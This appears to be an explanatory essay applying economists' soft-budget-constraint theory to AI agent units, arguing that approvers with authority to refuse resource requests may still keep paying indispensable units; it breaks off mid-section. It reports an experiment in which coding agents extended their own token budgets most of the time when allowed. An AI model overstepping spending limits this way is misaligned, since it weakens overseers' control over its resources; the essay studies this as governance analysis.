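# Soft budget constraints and AI units that an approver cannot afford to refuse

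## What is a soft budget constraint, and which objection does it answer?

A soft budget constraint is a spending limit that an organisation expects its funder to relax when it runs short. Under a hard budget constraint, the limit holds and an organisation that runs short must shrink or stop. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea in the 1970s to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could lose money year after year and stay open because the state covered their losses. Economists later found the same pattern in local governments, hospitals and other bodies that depend on outside funding. They explained it as a commitment problem, in which the funder sets a limit in good faith but finds, when the money runs out, that paying more costs less than letting the work stop.

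The idea is relevant to AI because organisations have begun to give ongoing jobs to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An AI unit is one or more such agents doing an ongoing job, with its own budget, permissions, data and procedures. Some people worry that these units could gradually gain more computing power and access than anyone intended. A common reply is that they cannot, because a person must approve each increase.

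### The objection

This is a good reply because an AI unit owns nothing. It gets every hour of computing, every password and every data feed from somebody who can withhold it, so it could accumulate resources only through many grants in a row. The approver, the person or body with final authority over those grants, can refuse a request merely because it is expensive, without being cleverer than the unit, understanding how it works or catching it doing something wrong. One refusal at any point in the series ends the accumulation.

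*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, contains the nearest published version of the objection. It argues that AI agents need computing power much as people need food, so whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over what it does. In practice, the usual control is a monthly budget cap on a team or on an API key, the credential through which software calls a model, according to a Microsoft post on the cost of AI agents.

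The same Microsoft post warns that a monthly cap acts on a total known only after the fact, so a runaway task can finish overspending before the cap takes effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may work at a speed and scale that human overseers cannot follow, and that emergency kill-switches might not work on them. These practical problems are serious, but they concern the tools for refusing agents, and better tools might solve them. The argument from soft budgets still applies even if the meter is exact, the switch works, the approver reads every request, and no agent ever takes anything without permission.

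### Having the authority to refuse, and being willing to

An approver has the authority to refuse if the rules require her signature and nobody can overrule her. Her refusal is credible if, when the time comes, she would still prefer to refuse despite what she would lose by it. For example, a parent who threatens to turn the car round and cancel the holiday has full authority to do so, but the children know the parent probably won't.

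The objection shows that the approver has the authority to refuse, but it assumes that she is willing to. *How to Count AIs* describes agents as facing a "hard resource constraint", meaning that they cannot act without resources. This is easily confused with a hard budget constraint, which means that a funder will not supply more. An agent can face the first constraint without the second. A hospital cannot operate without electricity, for example, and that is a large part of why utilities hesitate to cut one off. Similarly, an AI unit's need for computing power gives the approver leverage only if she is willing to let the unit stop.

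### The loss-making firms

In *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, the Polish version of a 2014 retrospective essay, Kornai dates the idea of the soft budget constraint to lectures he gave in Stockholm in 1976. He writes that in the older, Stalinist form of the socialist economy, textbooks declared that a firm's revenue must cover its spending, but in practice it did not have to. Managers had no strong reason to make a profit. If a firm lost money, the state covered the loss automatically or, from time to time, raised official prices to match the firm's costs.

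Reformers in Hungary, Yugoslavia and Poland then tried to make profit matter. They gave state firms more autonomy and rewarded managers financially for profitability, whereas previously managers had mainly had to fulfil the plan. Banks began to lend to firms, which raised the question of what to do when a firm could not repay. Hungary went furthest, yet Kornai concludes that the budgets of its state firms stayed soft, which suggests that rewarding profit is not enough to harden a budget. The small private businesses that had started to grow up alongside the state firms faced hard constraints throughout. Both kinds of firm operated in the same country during the same decade, so the difference seems to lie in their relation to the state.

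Kornai stresses that the firm asking for help is the weaker, subordinate party in this relation and that the rescuer dominates. The socialist state had about as much formal power over its firms as an approver could have, yet it kept paying. So the softness did not come from a lack of authority at the top.

Kornai's early work was mainly about how soft budget constraints affected whole economies. Kornai (1979), in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, distinguished three limits that a firm may hit as it tries to produce more: the physical resources available, the demand for its product, and its own budget. The limit that firms actually hit characterises the economic system. If a firm can always exceed its budget, it keeps expanding until it runs out of materials or workers. In *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say*, Kornai says that he sought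 to put the analysis of the working socialist economy on new foundations in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). The economist Gérard Roland, in an appreciation excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint*, summarises the book's central argument that loss-making state firms would never shut down, so their demand kept growing and barely responded to prices, which caused general shortage.

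Kornai later thought he had put too much weight on the first link. In the 2014 essay he still calls soft budgets necessary for chronic shortage, but no longer sufficient. The ban on large-scale private enterprise and the lack of free imports also mattered, and he admits that he censored himself on the subject while the system lasted. For AI units too, a soft budget removes a limit on spending, but something else has to push spending up.

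### Why expectation is part of the definition

The theory needs two parties, a funder and a supported unit with its own budget. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, says that the constraint softens when a unit's spending is no longer strictly tied to its earnings, because another institution will pay the excess. He measures softness by how likely the unit's decision-makers think it is that outside help will cover the excess. If *p* is that probability, the budget is perfectly hard at *p* = 0 and softens as *p* rises. In his later essay he adds that no budget is perfectly soft, since no unit can be entirely sure of its rescuer.

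A rescue, in this sense, is any extra resource, not only money, given to a unit that would otherwise have to cut or stop its work. The 1986 paper lists subsidies, tax exemptions and soft credits, and the later essay adds forgiven debts and increases in controlled prices.

People often use "soft budget constraint" as a synonym for "bailout", but Kornai objects to this. His retrospective essay *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014) holds that single bailouts do not create the syndrome, which develops only once rescue comes to be expected. This is because the theory is about conduct. Two firms might each receive the same subsidy in December. The first did not expect it and spent the year cutting costs and turning down risky projects. The second had counted on the money since January and did neither. Only the second firm had a soft budget constraint, even though the state's accounts for the two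 look identical.

A firm may also count on a rescue that never arrives, and Kornai notes that unfounded hopes shape behaviour too. Some expectations come from precedent, as when managers have watched the state save others in the same position. Others come from guessing at the rescuer's interests. In Kornai's example, managers reason that their firm is the only large employer in town and that the mayor's reputation would suffer if it went under. This second source of expectations matters a good deal for a new technology, because people can expect a rescue before one has ever happened, just by noticing how much depends on the unit.

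### An order-routing unit that runs out in September

Suppose a wholesaler has an AI unit that chooses the warehouse and carrier for each order. The company sets the unit's computing budget at $900,000 for the year, or $75,000 a month, and the chief executive, who is the approver, says in January that there will be no more. The unit spends $100,000 a month, so the money runs out at the end of September. Keeping the unit running until the new year would cost another $300,000.

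| Element | Hungarian state firm | Order-routing unit |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | The state and its banks | The chief executive |
| Supported unit | A firm with its own accounts | The agents, with their budget, permissions, data and procedures |
| Announced limit | Revenue must cover spending | $900,000 for the year |
| Running short | Losses, or a loan the firm cannot repay | An empty budget after nine months |
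| Rescue | Subsidy, tax relief, soft credit, a higher official price | $300,000 more, an advance on next year's budget, or a quiet charge to another department |
| Expectation | Managers count on the state | Plans for October to December assume that routing continues |

Most of the rows carry over easily. *p* is the hard one because it is a belief, so somebody has to hold it, though the holder need not be the software. The head of logistics decides how many orders go through the unit, an engineer chooses which model it runs on, and the sales staff promise customers delivery dates in November. Each acts on some view of what will happen if the money runs out, and those views shape the unit's settings and procedures.

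This also helps distinguish a soft budget from a simple mistake. By April the unit had spent $400,000 against a planned $300,000. If the head of logistics saw the figures and carried on because he expected the chief executive to pay in the end, the constraint was already soft, months before anyone asked for more money. If nobody checked the spending, the overrun was an accident. Such accidents seem to be fairly common. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports anecdotes of researchers using up their budgets alarmingly fast, and of one student who used a whole course's allowance of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure use. An instructor who tops up the allowance once has made a single rescue, and the budget becomes soft when next year's students plan their projects around getting another.

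Requests for more resources may well become routine. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that an agent close to exhausting its budget should simplify its approach, reduce quality or negotiate for more resources, where ordinary software would fail. The first two options help the approver, since a unit that can route orders more crudely and cheaply can shrink. But the paper also observes that terminating an agent may throw away learned strategies and half-finished plans, which gives her a reason to hesitate.

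If, in October, going without the unit until a replacement works would cost the company more than the $300,000 she saves by refusing, the unit is indispensable. She will then not want to carry out the refusal she announced in January, even though she still has the authority to do so.

### Where the comparison is loose

Kornai's account relies on organisations' drive to expand when things go well and to survive when they are in trouble. An AI unit may have nothing like this drive to survive. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default explicitly value money or their own freedom, and warns that designing them to do so could be dangerous.

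An experiment in Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* gives some idea of what this looks like. Ramp, which sells software for controlling company spending, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fix programming problems on a budget of 50,000 tokens each. The agent could see a running count of the tokens it had used and a warning that overspending would fail the task. It also had a tool for requesting a bigger budget, but never used it in more than 5,000 turns. Ramp then made the agent decide, on reaching the limit, whether to extend its own budget. It did so 97% of the time when the wording made approval the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. Ramp's explanation is that stopping would have meant sabotaging a task the agent had been told to finish.

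Ramp has an interest in concluding that companies need outside spending controls, and short coding tasks are not much like a standing job, but the pattern is still informative. These agents did not lobby for money, as a Hungarian factory director might have, but they took it when offered, and attachment to the assignment was apparently enough to make them do so. Kornai makes a similar point about hospitals, fire brigades and armies, where identifying with the work is enough to drive spending up. At the wholesaler, the head of logistics would probably do the lobbying, and he or she has an ordinary survival motive.

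A second gap is more damaging because it limits what the theory can prove. Suppose the unit is on budget in June and its managers ask for $400,000 so that it can also negotiate rates with the carriers. If the chief executive refuses, orders still go out as before, so the money would fund growth rather than a rescue. The theory gives no reason to doubt her refusal, and the objection stands for such requests. This is a large concession, since the original worry was about accumulation, which is a form of growth.

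A smaller difficulty is that the routing unit sells nothing, so its spending can't be compared with revenue, as it could for Kornai's firms. If the unit overspent because orders rose by a third, the extra $300,000 may just be the cost of more business, in which case paying it is sensible budgeting. Kornai did extend the concept to public bodies funded by an allotted budget, so it can apply to the unit, but someone has to separate waste from extra work before calling the unit's budget soft.

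### What is established and what is new

Economists have long accepted that funders with full authority to refuse often pay anyway, and that units behave differently when they expect the money. *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints* (2025) traces this work from Kornai, through formal treatments such as *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003), to recent papers on when a higher tier of government can credibly refuse to rescue a lower one. The 2025 paper is about public finance, and nobody appears to have published an analysis that replaces the town or state firm with an AI unit.

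The closest existing work addresses different questions. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* is about the US government supporting AI companies, not a company supporting its own AI unit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an owner who delegates computing capacity to an AI agent, which splits it between useful services and an unauthorised task. In its basic model, the owner cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity but can freely choose how much to delegate. It is doubtful whether the wholesaler's chief executive has that freedom in October. The history of Hungarian industry cannot settle the empirical questions of whether real organisations come to depend so heavily on AI units and whether their staff come to count on the money.

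## Why does a funder pay after saying it will not?

The wholesaler's chief executive ruled out extra money in January and may well pay it in October. If she does, it may be because she meant what she said but later found that paying cost less than refusing, or because she never much minded paying. Economists have developed both explanations, mostly for governments and state firms, and the two call for different remedies.

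### Six motives for a rescue

Maskin and colleagues list six motives that lead funders to pay. Some fit an approver of AI units much better than others.

- The funder has already invested and hopes to get something back. A bank may lend again to a struggling debtor because a working firm can repay part of the old loan and a closed one can't. An approver who has paid for an AI unit that doesn't work yet is in much the same position.
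- The funder fears political trouble. Governments keep firms open to avoid layoffs and lost votes. An AI unit has no vote, and it may have replaced people who did, so saving jobs is a weak motive here. Complaints from the customers and departments that use the unit are a stronger one.
- The funder feels responsible for the unit, as a parent does for a child. Economists call this paternalism. An approver might feel it towards the staff who run an AI unit, and probably less towards the software.
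- The people in charge would look bad. Closing a unit means admitting that somebody was wrong to approve it. An executive who has told shareholders about an AI programme has an obvious reason to keep it going.
- The failure would spread to others, as when a bank is "too big to fail". An AI unit can create the same problem if other units rely on its output.
- Somebody has bribed the funder. The unit need not do the bribing, since the manager who runs it or the vendor who supplies it could.

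Several of these can operate at once. For AI units the investment, the embarrassment and the spread of failure look like the important ones.

However, a motive for paying in October does not explain what happened in January. If the chief executive could foresee that she would end up paying, she could have planned for it or prevented the situation from arising. To explain January's events, we need to know who decides what, and in which order.

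### The manager moves first

*The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship* (Schaffer 1989) is an early treatment of rescue as a problem of timing. A central authority, such as a ministry, wants a firm's manager to work hard and warns him that it will not cover his losses. The manager then decides how hard to work. If he shirks, the firm runs short of money. The ministry decides whether to pay only after this happens.

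An example with invented numbers shows why the warning fails. Suppose the firm is worth 10 to the ministry if the manager works hard. If he shirks, the ministry can spend 3 to save output worth 7, which leaves it with 4, or it can refuse and get nothing. The manager loses 2 in effort if he works hard, and would lose 5 if the firm closed. If he believed the warning, he would work, because losing 2 is better than losing 5. But he can see that the ministry will prefer 4 to nothing. So he shirks and loses nothing, and the ministry ends up with 4 instead of 10.

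Both the ministry and the manager are acting sensibly. Yet the ministry would be better off if it could not pay at all, because then the manager would work. It would also be better off if rescues were more expensive. If a rescue cost 8, the ministry would not pay for one to save output worth 7. The manager would know this and work, and the ministry would get its 10 without having to refuse a rescue.

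At the wholesaler, the head of logistics is in the manager's position. He could spend the spring moving simple orders to a cheaper model and tidying up the unit's procedures. This is tedious work, and if he expects the chief executive to pay in October anyway, he has little reason to do it.

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, place Schaffer's paper in a literature that had not settled why centralised systems in particular should suffer from the problem, since a private bank might also find, after the fact, that a rescue pays. They answer that private lenders can have the same problem, and that soft budget constraints are the normal state of affairs. They therefore try to explain how anyone avoids them, and look to markets in which capital is spread among many lenders.

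### A project that should never have begun

The manager in Schaffer's story could have done well but chose not to, whereas the managers in Dewatripont and Maskin's basic model could not have, because their projects were poor from the start. The version of that model below adds the assumptions that an unfinished project has some scrap value and that a finished one may benefit outsiders.

1. A manager proposes a project, which is either good or poor. He knows which it is. The funder knows only how common good projects are.
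2. The funder pays an outlay of 1 to start it.
3. A good project finishes and pays off. A poor one has produced nothing yet, and the funder can now see that it is poor.
4. The funder either stops the poor project and recovers what she can (liquidation), or pays another 1 to finish it (rescue).

If she finishes it, the poor project brings in money *Rp*. It also gives the manager a private benefit *Bp*, such as experience and reputation, and brings others a benefit *Ep*. If she stops it, she recovers *RL*, and the manager gets *BL*, which is negative because the failure hurts him. A funder who cares about everyone's gains will rescue when

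*Rp* + *Bp* + *Ep* − 1 > *RL* + *BL*.

The project was a mistake from the beginning if its benefits do not cover both outlays:

*Rp* + *Bp* + *Ep* < 2.

Both conditions can hold at once, because the finished project would cost the funder 2 at the start but only 1 more once she has spent 1.

Suppose the wholesaler's head of customer service proposes a new AI unit to handle returned goods. One unit of money in the model is $1 million. The project turns out poor. Finishing it would bring in *Rp* = 0.9 and be worth *Bp* = 0.3 to the manager and *Ep* = 0.4 to others. Stopping it would recover *RL* = 0.5, perhaps from computing the company had paid for and can use elsewhere, but would leave the manager worse off by 0.2 (*BL* = −0.2).

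Halfway through the project, a rescue is worth 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.6 and stopping is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so a chief executive who counts everything pays for the rescue. The table gives the results for the whole project, including all outlays.

| Course of events | Manager's gain | Money alone | Everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never started | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Started, then stopped | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
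| Started, then rescued | 0.3 | −1.1 | −0.4 |

Overall, the funder would have done best never to start. But by the time she learns this, she has already started, and losing $400,000 is better than losing $700,000.

The funder will rescue a project if stopping it would lose more value than refusing would save. The finished project is worth 1.6 and the stopped one 0.3, so refusing would save 1 but lose 1.3. This makes the returns unit indispensable in the sense used for the order-routing unit, even though the company would have been better off without it from the start.

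### When does a manager propose a poor project?

The manager gains 0.3 from a rescue and loses 0.2 from a refusal, so his decision depends on how likely he thinks a rescue is. Kornai's *p*, the probability that managers give to being rescued, is exactly what the model needs here. Proposing a poor project is worthwhile for him when

*p* × *Bp* + (1 − *p*) × *BL* > 0,

which rearranges to *p* > −*BL* / (*Bp* − *BL*). With these numbers the threshold is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

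The chief executive can attract poor projects even if she refuses to rescue most failing ones. In this example, managers will come forward with them if they think she pays more than 40% of the time. To deter them, she would have to refuse at least 60% of the time, and managers would have to know it. The threshold would rise if failure were worse for managers. With *BL* at −0.6, a manager would come forward only if he thought the chance of rescue was greater than two in three.

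Dewatripont and Maskin concentrate on the case where the manager gains if a project is finished and loses if it is stopped, because the threat of stopping it can deter him only in that case. He would never propose a project if he lost even when it was finished, and no refusal would deter him if he gained even when it was stopped. I suspect some AI projects are of this last kind, at least where having launched an AI programme looks good on a CV whatever became of it. A firm refusal would then still limit the losses but would not deter poor proposals.

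The chief executive can foresee all this, but she still approves projects because the good ones come mixed in with the poor ones. Suppose a good project costs $1 million and yields benefits of $1.8 million, and three proposals in four are good. Funding all of them gains $800,000 on each good project and loses $400,000 on each poor one, an average gain of $500,000 per proposal. If she could commit herself to refusing rescues, nobody would propose the poor projects, and the gain would average $600,000 across the original number of proposals. Her inability to commit therefore costs her $100,000 per proposal, less than the $500,000 she would forgo by turning everything down.

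The paper discusses two obvious solutions in footnotes. One is for the funder to pay managers to withdraw before she spends the first million. She would offer slightly more than a manager with a poor project expects to gain from it, but less than a manager with a good one does, so that only those with poor projects would accept. But the offer may also attract a third group, whose projects are so bad that nobody would ever finish them, but who would apply to collect the fee. Similarly, a company that paid staff to withdraw bad AI proposals would presumably soon lead them to submit many more.

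She could also threaten to punish managers who bring her poor projects. But as Dewatripont and Maskin note, the threat may not be very credible if she needs the same manager to complete the work. With an AI unit, it seems quite likely that she will need him if he set up its permissions and procedures and is the only one who understands them.

### Would a harder-nosed funder refuse?

A funder who counts only money would instead refuse to finish the returns unit. Finishing it would cost 1 and bring in 0.9, a loss of 0.1, whereas stopping would recover 0.5. A manager who knew that she counted only money would never have proposed the project.

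The example is in fact rather delicate. Suppose the chief executive counts the benefit to others but gives no weight to how the manager feels about his career. Rescue is then worth 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3, and stopping is worth 0.5, so she refuses too. She pays only if she counts both. This suits a benevolent ministry better than a company, where I would expect the person at the top to give fairly little weight to a subordinate's embarrassment. (The benefit to others is less clear-cut. If it goes to other departments of the same company, it is money to the chief executive, though not to a finance director who looks only at the unit's own accounts.)

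Companies cannot avoid the problem by caring only about profit, because the funder in the original paper is already a bank that maximises profit. The bank gets nothing from an unfinished project, so it lends again whenever it expects to get back more than the second outlay of 1, even if it expects less than the total outlay of 2 and so loses money overall. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a lender who also counted the manager's benefit would refinance even more readily, so kindness would worsen a problem that exists without it.

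The same thing happens in the returns unit if the finished project brings in 1.6 in money instead of 0.9 and the scrap value stays at 0.5. A funder who counts only money now compares a net 0.6 from finishing with 0.5 from scrapping and pays, and she ends up 0.4 worse off than if she had never begun.

For a purely commercial funder, the trap covers every project whose money return lies between 1 + *RL* and 2. That range runs from 1.5 to 2 if the scrap value is 0.5, and from 1 to 2 if there is no scrap value. So the less a stopped unit leaves behind, the more often she will pay for something she regrets. When a company stops an AI unit, it can put the unspent computing to other uses. But *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* suggests that terminating an agent throws away learned strategies and half-finished plans, and if so, there may not be much else to recover.

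### Is this just throwing good money after bad?

Dewatripont and Maskin say that sunk costs undermine a funder's threat to stop. They mean nearly the opposite of the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on with something because one has already spent so much on it, which people often blame for repeated rescues. In their account, the funder disregards what it has already spent and pays again because it expects the return from continuing to exceed the further cost.

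The rescue condition compares what the funder gets from paying another 1 with what she gets from stopping. It does not include the money already spent, so she would make the same choice if the first outlay had been 5 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. Someone committing the sunk cost fallacy would be more determined to continue after the larger outlay, because there would be more to justify.

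The first outlay matters because it can't be recovered, so the funder weighs only what remains to be spent. In January the chief executive must spend $2 million to get a finished returns unit, and it isn't worth that much. By the summer she needs to spend only $1 million more, and the unit is worth that. She is right to ignore the sunk cost, but she ends up spending $2 million on a unit that isn't worth it. An approver who refused to put more money into any project that had already wasted some would be making a mistake about each project, but managers with poor projects would learn not to bring them to her.

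The sunk cost fallacy surely exists too, and it can produce rescues that fail even the forward-looking test. If the funder who counts only money still paid to finish the original returns unit, giving up 0.5 to lose 0.1, pride or regret might well be the reason. Teaching approvers to ignore what they have already spent would prevent these mistaken rescues, but not the ones that make sense at the time, which managers can most easily predict.

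### Does autonomy make rescues more common?

Hungary's reformers gave state firms more autonomy, but the firms' budgets stayed soft. In 1991, Wang offered a reason why autonomy might even increase rescues. Suppose the funder has some chance of spotting a poor project before she pays for it. If she gives managers more autonomy, she sees less of their work and spots fewer poor projects. More poor projects then start, and once they have, she finds it worthwhile to finish them.

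Suppose managers make 100 proposals, of which 25 are poor. A chief executive who reviews them closely catches 15 of the poor ones and later rescues the other 10. If she delegates the review to someone who catches only 5, she later rescues 20. Rescues double even though she is no more lenient than before. This matters for companies that let AI agents start work on their own, because they skip the review that would have come before any money was spent.

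Other economists reached the opposite conclusion, that autonomy can harden the budget. Olivier Debande and Guido Friebel gave one such case in 1995. *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization* (Schmidt, 1995) supports it with a model in which a change of owner changes who has inside information about the firm. By selling the firm to its manager, the government commits itself to rewarding him for cutting costs and to a harder budget. This may work because a government that no longer knows what a firm needs will find it difficult to fit a subsidy to that need. *Decision Rights, Residual Claim and Performance* (Zhang, 1995) makes a similar claim about Chinese state firms, that managers' discretion improved efficiency directly, by giving them better incentives, and indirectly, by hardening the budget.

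Debande and Friebel (1997) were less optimistic in *Privatization and Managerial Efficiency*. They consider a government that wants to preserve jobs and steady its finances, and a firm that needs money and managerial effort to restructure. The government does not know how able the manager is. Able managers restructure a privatised firm because they keep the profits, but poor ones shirk. Since the government has given up control over them, privatisation can still lead to a soft budget constraint.

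These results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of a funder's ignorance depends on when it occurs. A funder who cannot judge projects well before the first outlay will finance some poor ones, as in Wang's model. If she cannot judge a project well afterwards, a rescue is worth less to her and she is more likely to refuse. Dewatripont and Maskin rely on this later ignorance. When a second lender has to finance the rescue and cannot tell how carefully the original lender has looked after the project, the original lender takes less care, which makes the project less worth saving.

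A company that lets an AI unit start projects without review, but keeps complete logs of the unit's work, might know little about a project when it could still refuse it with little loss, and a great deal once rescuing it had become attractive. I would keep the logs, as they have other uses, but this problem suggests reviewing projects before the first outlay. All of this comes from models, which can establish that an effect is possible but not how large it is.

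### Funders who wanted to pay all along

The explanations so far assume that the funder regrets being the kind of funder that pays. In *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) argue instead that politicians subsidise inefficient firms because they want the inefficiency.

Their examples are hard to explain by a funder's lack of resolve. State airlines such as Air France and Olympic Airways were notoriously overstaffed. The Italian state steel company had plants near Naples that employed people but never produced anything. American government agencies providing municipal services typically employed 20 to 30% more people than private contractors for the same output. The surplus workers were often the governing party's supporters, and the jobs paid more than they could have earned elsewhere.

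The model has a politician and a manager, with the treasury as a passive source of money. The firm can employ *L* more workers than it needs, each at a wage *w*. The politician gets a political benefit *B*(*L*) from these jobs. (This *B* is unrelated to the manager's *Bp* above.) He can send the firm a subsidy *T*, which does him political harm *C*(*T*) because the finance ministry and the taxpayers will object. An important assumption is that *C*(*T*) is generally smaller than *T*, because the money isn't his.

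When the politician controls hiring and nobody pays bribes, he adds surplus workers until

*B*′(*L*) = *w* × *C*′(*T*),

which means that the political benefit of one more worker equals the political cost of the subsidy for that worker's wage. Suppose a surplus worker costs $40,000 a year, and each extra dollar of subsidy costs the politician the equivalent of 50 cents. He will go on hiring as long as another worker is worth more than $20,000 to him. At the margin the public pays $40,000 for something worth half as much to the person who chose it, and he is quite content.

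In this case, the politician uses the subsidy to buy jobs, and he would agree to the same deal at the start of the year as at the end. So he has no commitment problem, and he does not intend to enforce any limit he announces.

Giving managers more autonomy also increases subsidies in this account, but for a different reason than Wang's. When the politician controls hiring, he can spend the firm's own profits on surplus workers before he needs to subsidize it. Once managers control hiring, he has to pay them to hire those workers. Shleifer and Vishny find that surplus employment then falls and subsidies rise. They suggest this may have happened in Russia in the late 1980s, when enterprise managers took control and subsidies went up.

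### Telling the two stories apart

Shleifer and Vishny argue against theories in which a well-meaning politician is badly informed. They say everyone knew which British coal mines were inefficient, and politicians kept them open anyway. This is a good argument against those theories, but a weaker one against Dewatripont and Maskin, whose funder knows the project is poor by the time she pays for the second half. A government could have known exactly how bad a mine was and still have judged that closing it would cost more than keeping it open.

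Some of their other evidence is stronger. In the few places where governments gave state managers contracts that rewarded efficiency, such as French Africa, politicians often cancelled the contracts when managers began to lay people off. A funder that wanted to stop paying but couldn't commit to it should have welcomed the layoffs. Funding a plant that only ever had a payroll also looks more like buying jobs than like a reluctant rescue.

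Shleifer and Vishny accept that poor information is a plausible explanation when projects are new and uncertain, as in research and development. AI units probably fit this description at first, when no one can be sure what they will cost or whether they will work. Once a unit has run for a few years and everyone knows its costs, it is more like the coal mine, and the political explanation deserves more weight.

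A corporate executive might fund a surplus because he wants to tell the board that his division runs on AI, or because he likes being in charge of a large computing budget. The surplus would then be agents, rather than workers, doing work that nobody needs. Like the politician, he is spending other people's money, so he gives each dollar less weight than he would give his own. An outsider may think he depends on the unit and cannot refuse it, even though he has never tried to.

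One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the approver would accept an arrangement that forced her to refuse. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the funder would want one because it would keep poor projects away. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, politicians never want to give up control over a firm. So a chief executive who asks her board to make next year's limit binding probably has a commitment problem, while one who resists every such proposal may not.

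If a cheap replacement becomes available, the chief executive should let the unit go, provided she was paying only because stopping was expensive. The executive with the large computing budget will find a reason to keep it if he wanted the unit for its own sake. Making refusal less expensive would solve her problem but not his. To solve his, the company would have to make the money cost him more or have somebody else approve the spending.

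## If a unit is indispensable, must the approver grant everything it asks for?

An approver can need a unit without needing everything its managers ask for. The wholesaler's chief executive may be unable to let order routing stop but still able to refuse the request for carrier negotiation. If this holds in general, an indispensable unit can count on being kept running, but the approver can still refuse to expand it.

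The answer depends on the difference between total and marginal value. A unit's total value is what the approver would lose if the whole unit stopped. The marginal value of an addition is what she would lose by going without it.

Suppose a unit produces benefits worth 100 a year on a budget of 10, and 104 on a budget of 20. The approver is left with 100 − 10 = 90 if she refuses the increase and the unit carries on as before, but only 104 − 20 = 84 if she grants it. So she refuses, and anyone who knows the figures can predict that she will.

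Now suppose the approver must choose between a budget of 20 and no unit at all. Paying leaves her with 84 and refusing leaves her with nothing, so she pays. Only the consequence of refusing has changed from before, not the unit's usefulness or her generosity.

### The reversion budget

The reversion budget is what a unit keeps if the approver refuses its request. If *V*(*B*) is the value the unit produces on a budget *B*, and *R* is the reversion budget, she will approve a request for *B* when

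*V*(*B*) − *V*(*R*) ≥ *B* − *R*.

The left side is the value the request adds, and the right side is its cost. When *R* is zero, the addition is the entire unit, so she compares the unit's total value with its total cost.

The table extends the example by assuming that the unit would produce 60 on a budget of 5, that each 1 spent between 10 and 20 adds 0.4, and that spending above 20 adds nothing. The unit's managers want as much money as they can get, and the approver can only accept or reject their proposal.

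| Reversion budget | What she keeps if she refuses | Largest budget she would approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 5 | 55 | 49 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 (no increase) |
| 20 | 84 | 20 (no increase) |

The managers can get more when the unit would keep less after a refusal. With a reversion budget of zero, they could ask for 104, more than ten times what the unit needs, and the approver would be no worse off agreeing than refusing. A high reversion budget also has a drawback, because the managers will never propose a cut. In the last row, this keeps the budget at 20, although she would prefer 10.

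This result comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They had in mind places where a school board or public agency proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. The proposer is called the agenda setter. The law usually fixes what happens after a no vote, and the setter cannot change it. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass, though not necessarily out of greed, since a superintendent may sincerely believe that schools need the money.

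One of their illustrations is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one. But voters will accept a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one that they all think is too expensive.

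By the same logic, voters can be better off when the setter may raise some taxes without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse. The service then survives a no vote, so the setter has less to threaten them with.

Oregon's school budget votes come close to a test of this. Districts needed voters' approval to levy more than an amount calculated from a base that went back to their 1916 spending, and in many districts that base was very low or zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited the setters' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win large budgets. A school that must close if the vote fails is a fair comparison for an AI unit that must stop if its budget is refused. One important difference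 is that Oregon's voters could not propose a smaller budget, whereas a chief executive usually can.

In the 1970s, Congress was considering a bill to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years, to get rid of the useless ones. Romer and Rosenthal also warned that this popular reform could strengthen the agencies whose work a majority wanted to continue, especially if overworked committees reviewed them carelessly. A company might adopt a similar rule, under which every AI unit's budget lapses in December unless its managers justify it afresh. This would work well for units nobody needs, but it would cut order routing's reversion budget from 10 to zero. The company could instead review the whole budget each year and let the old one continue until the approver decides.

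### Niskanen's bureaus

Romer and Rosenthal built on the work of William Niskanen, an economist who tried to explain why government agencies grow. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), Niskanen observed that a shop sells goods one at a time, while an agency offers its sponsor, typically a legislature, a whole year's output in exchange for a whole year's budget. The sponsor therefore faces an all-or-nothing choice. Niskanen assumed that bureaucrats want the largest total budget they can get, because their salary, reputation, power and ease of running the agency all tend to rise with it.

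In his numerical example, the first unit of output is worth 200 to the public and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. A competitive industry would produce 100 units for 10,000 and leave its customers 5,000 better off. The bureau produces about 167 units on a budget of 19,444, which equals their total value to the public, so the public gains nothing. The last unit costs about 158 to produce and is worth about 33. The sponsor pays for it because it can only buy the whole package. If it could buy one unit at a time, it would stop much earlier.

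In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), Niskanen developed this into a general theory and concluded that most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsors. If he were right about AI units, the distinction between total and marginal value would give the approver very little protection, because an indispensable unit could take nearly everything it was worth.

### What the critics changed

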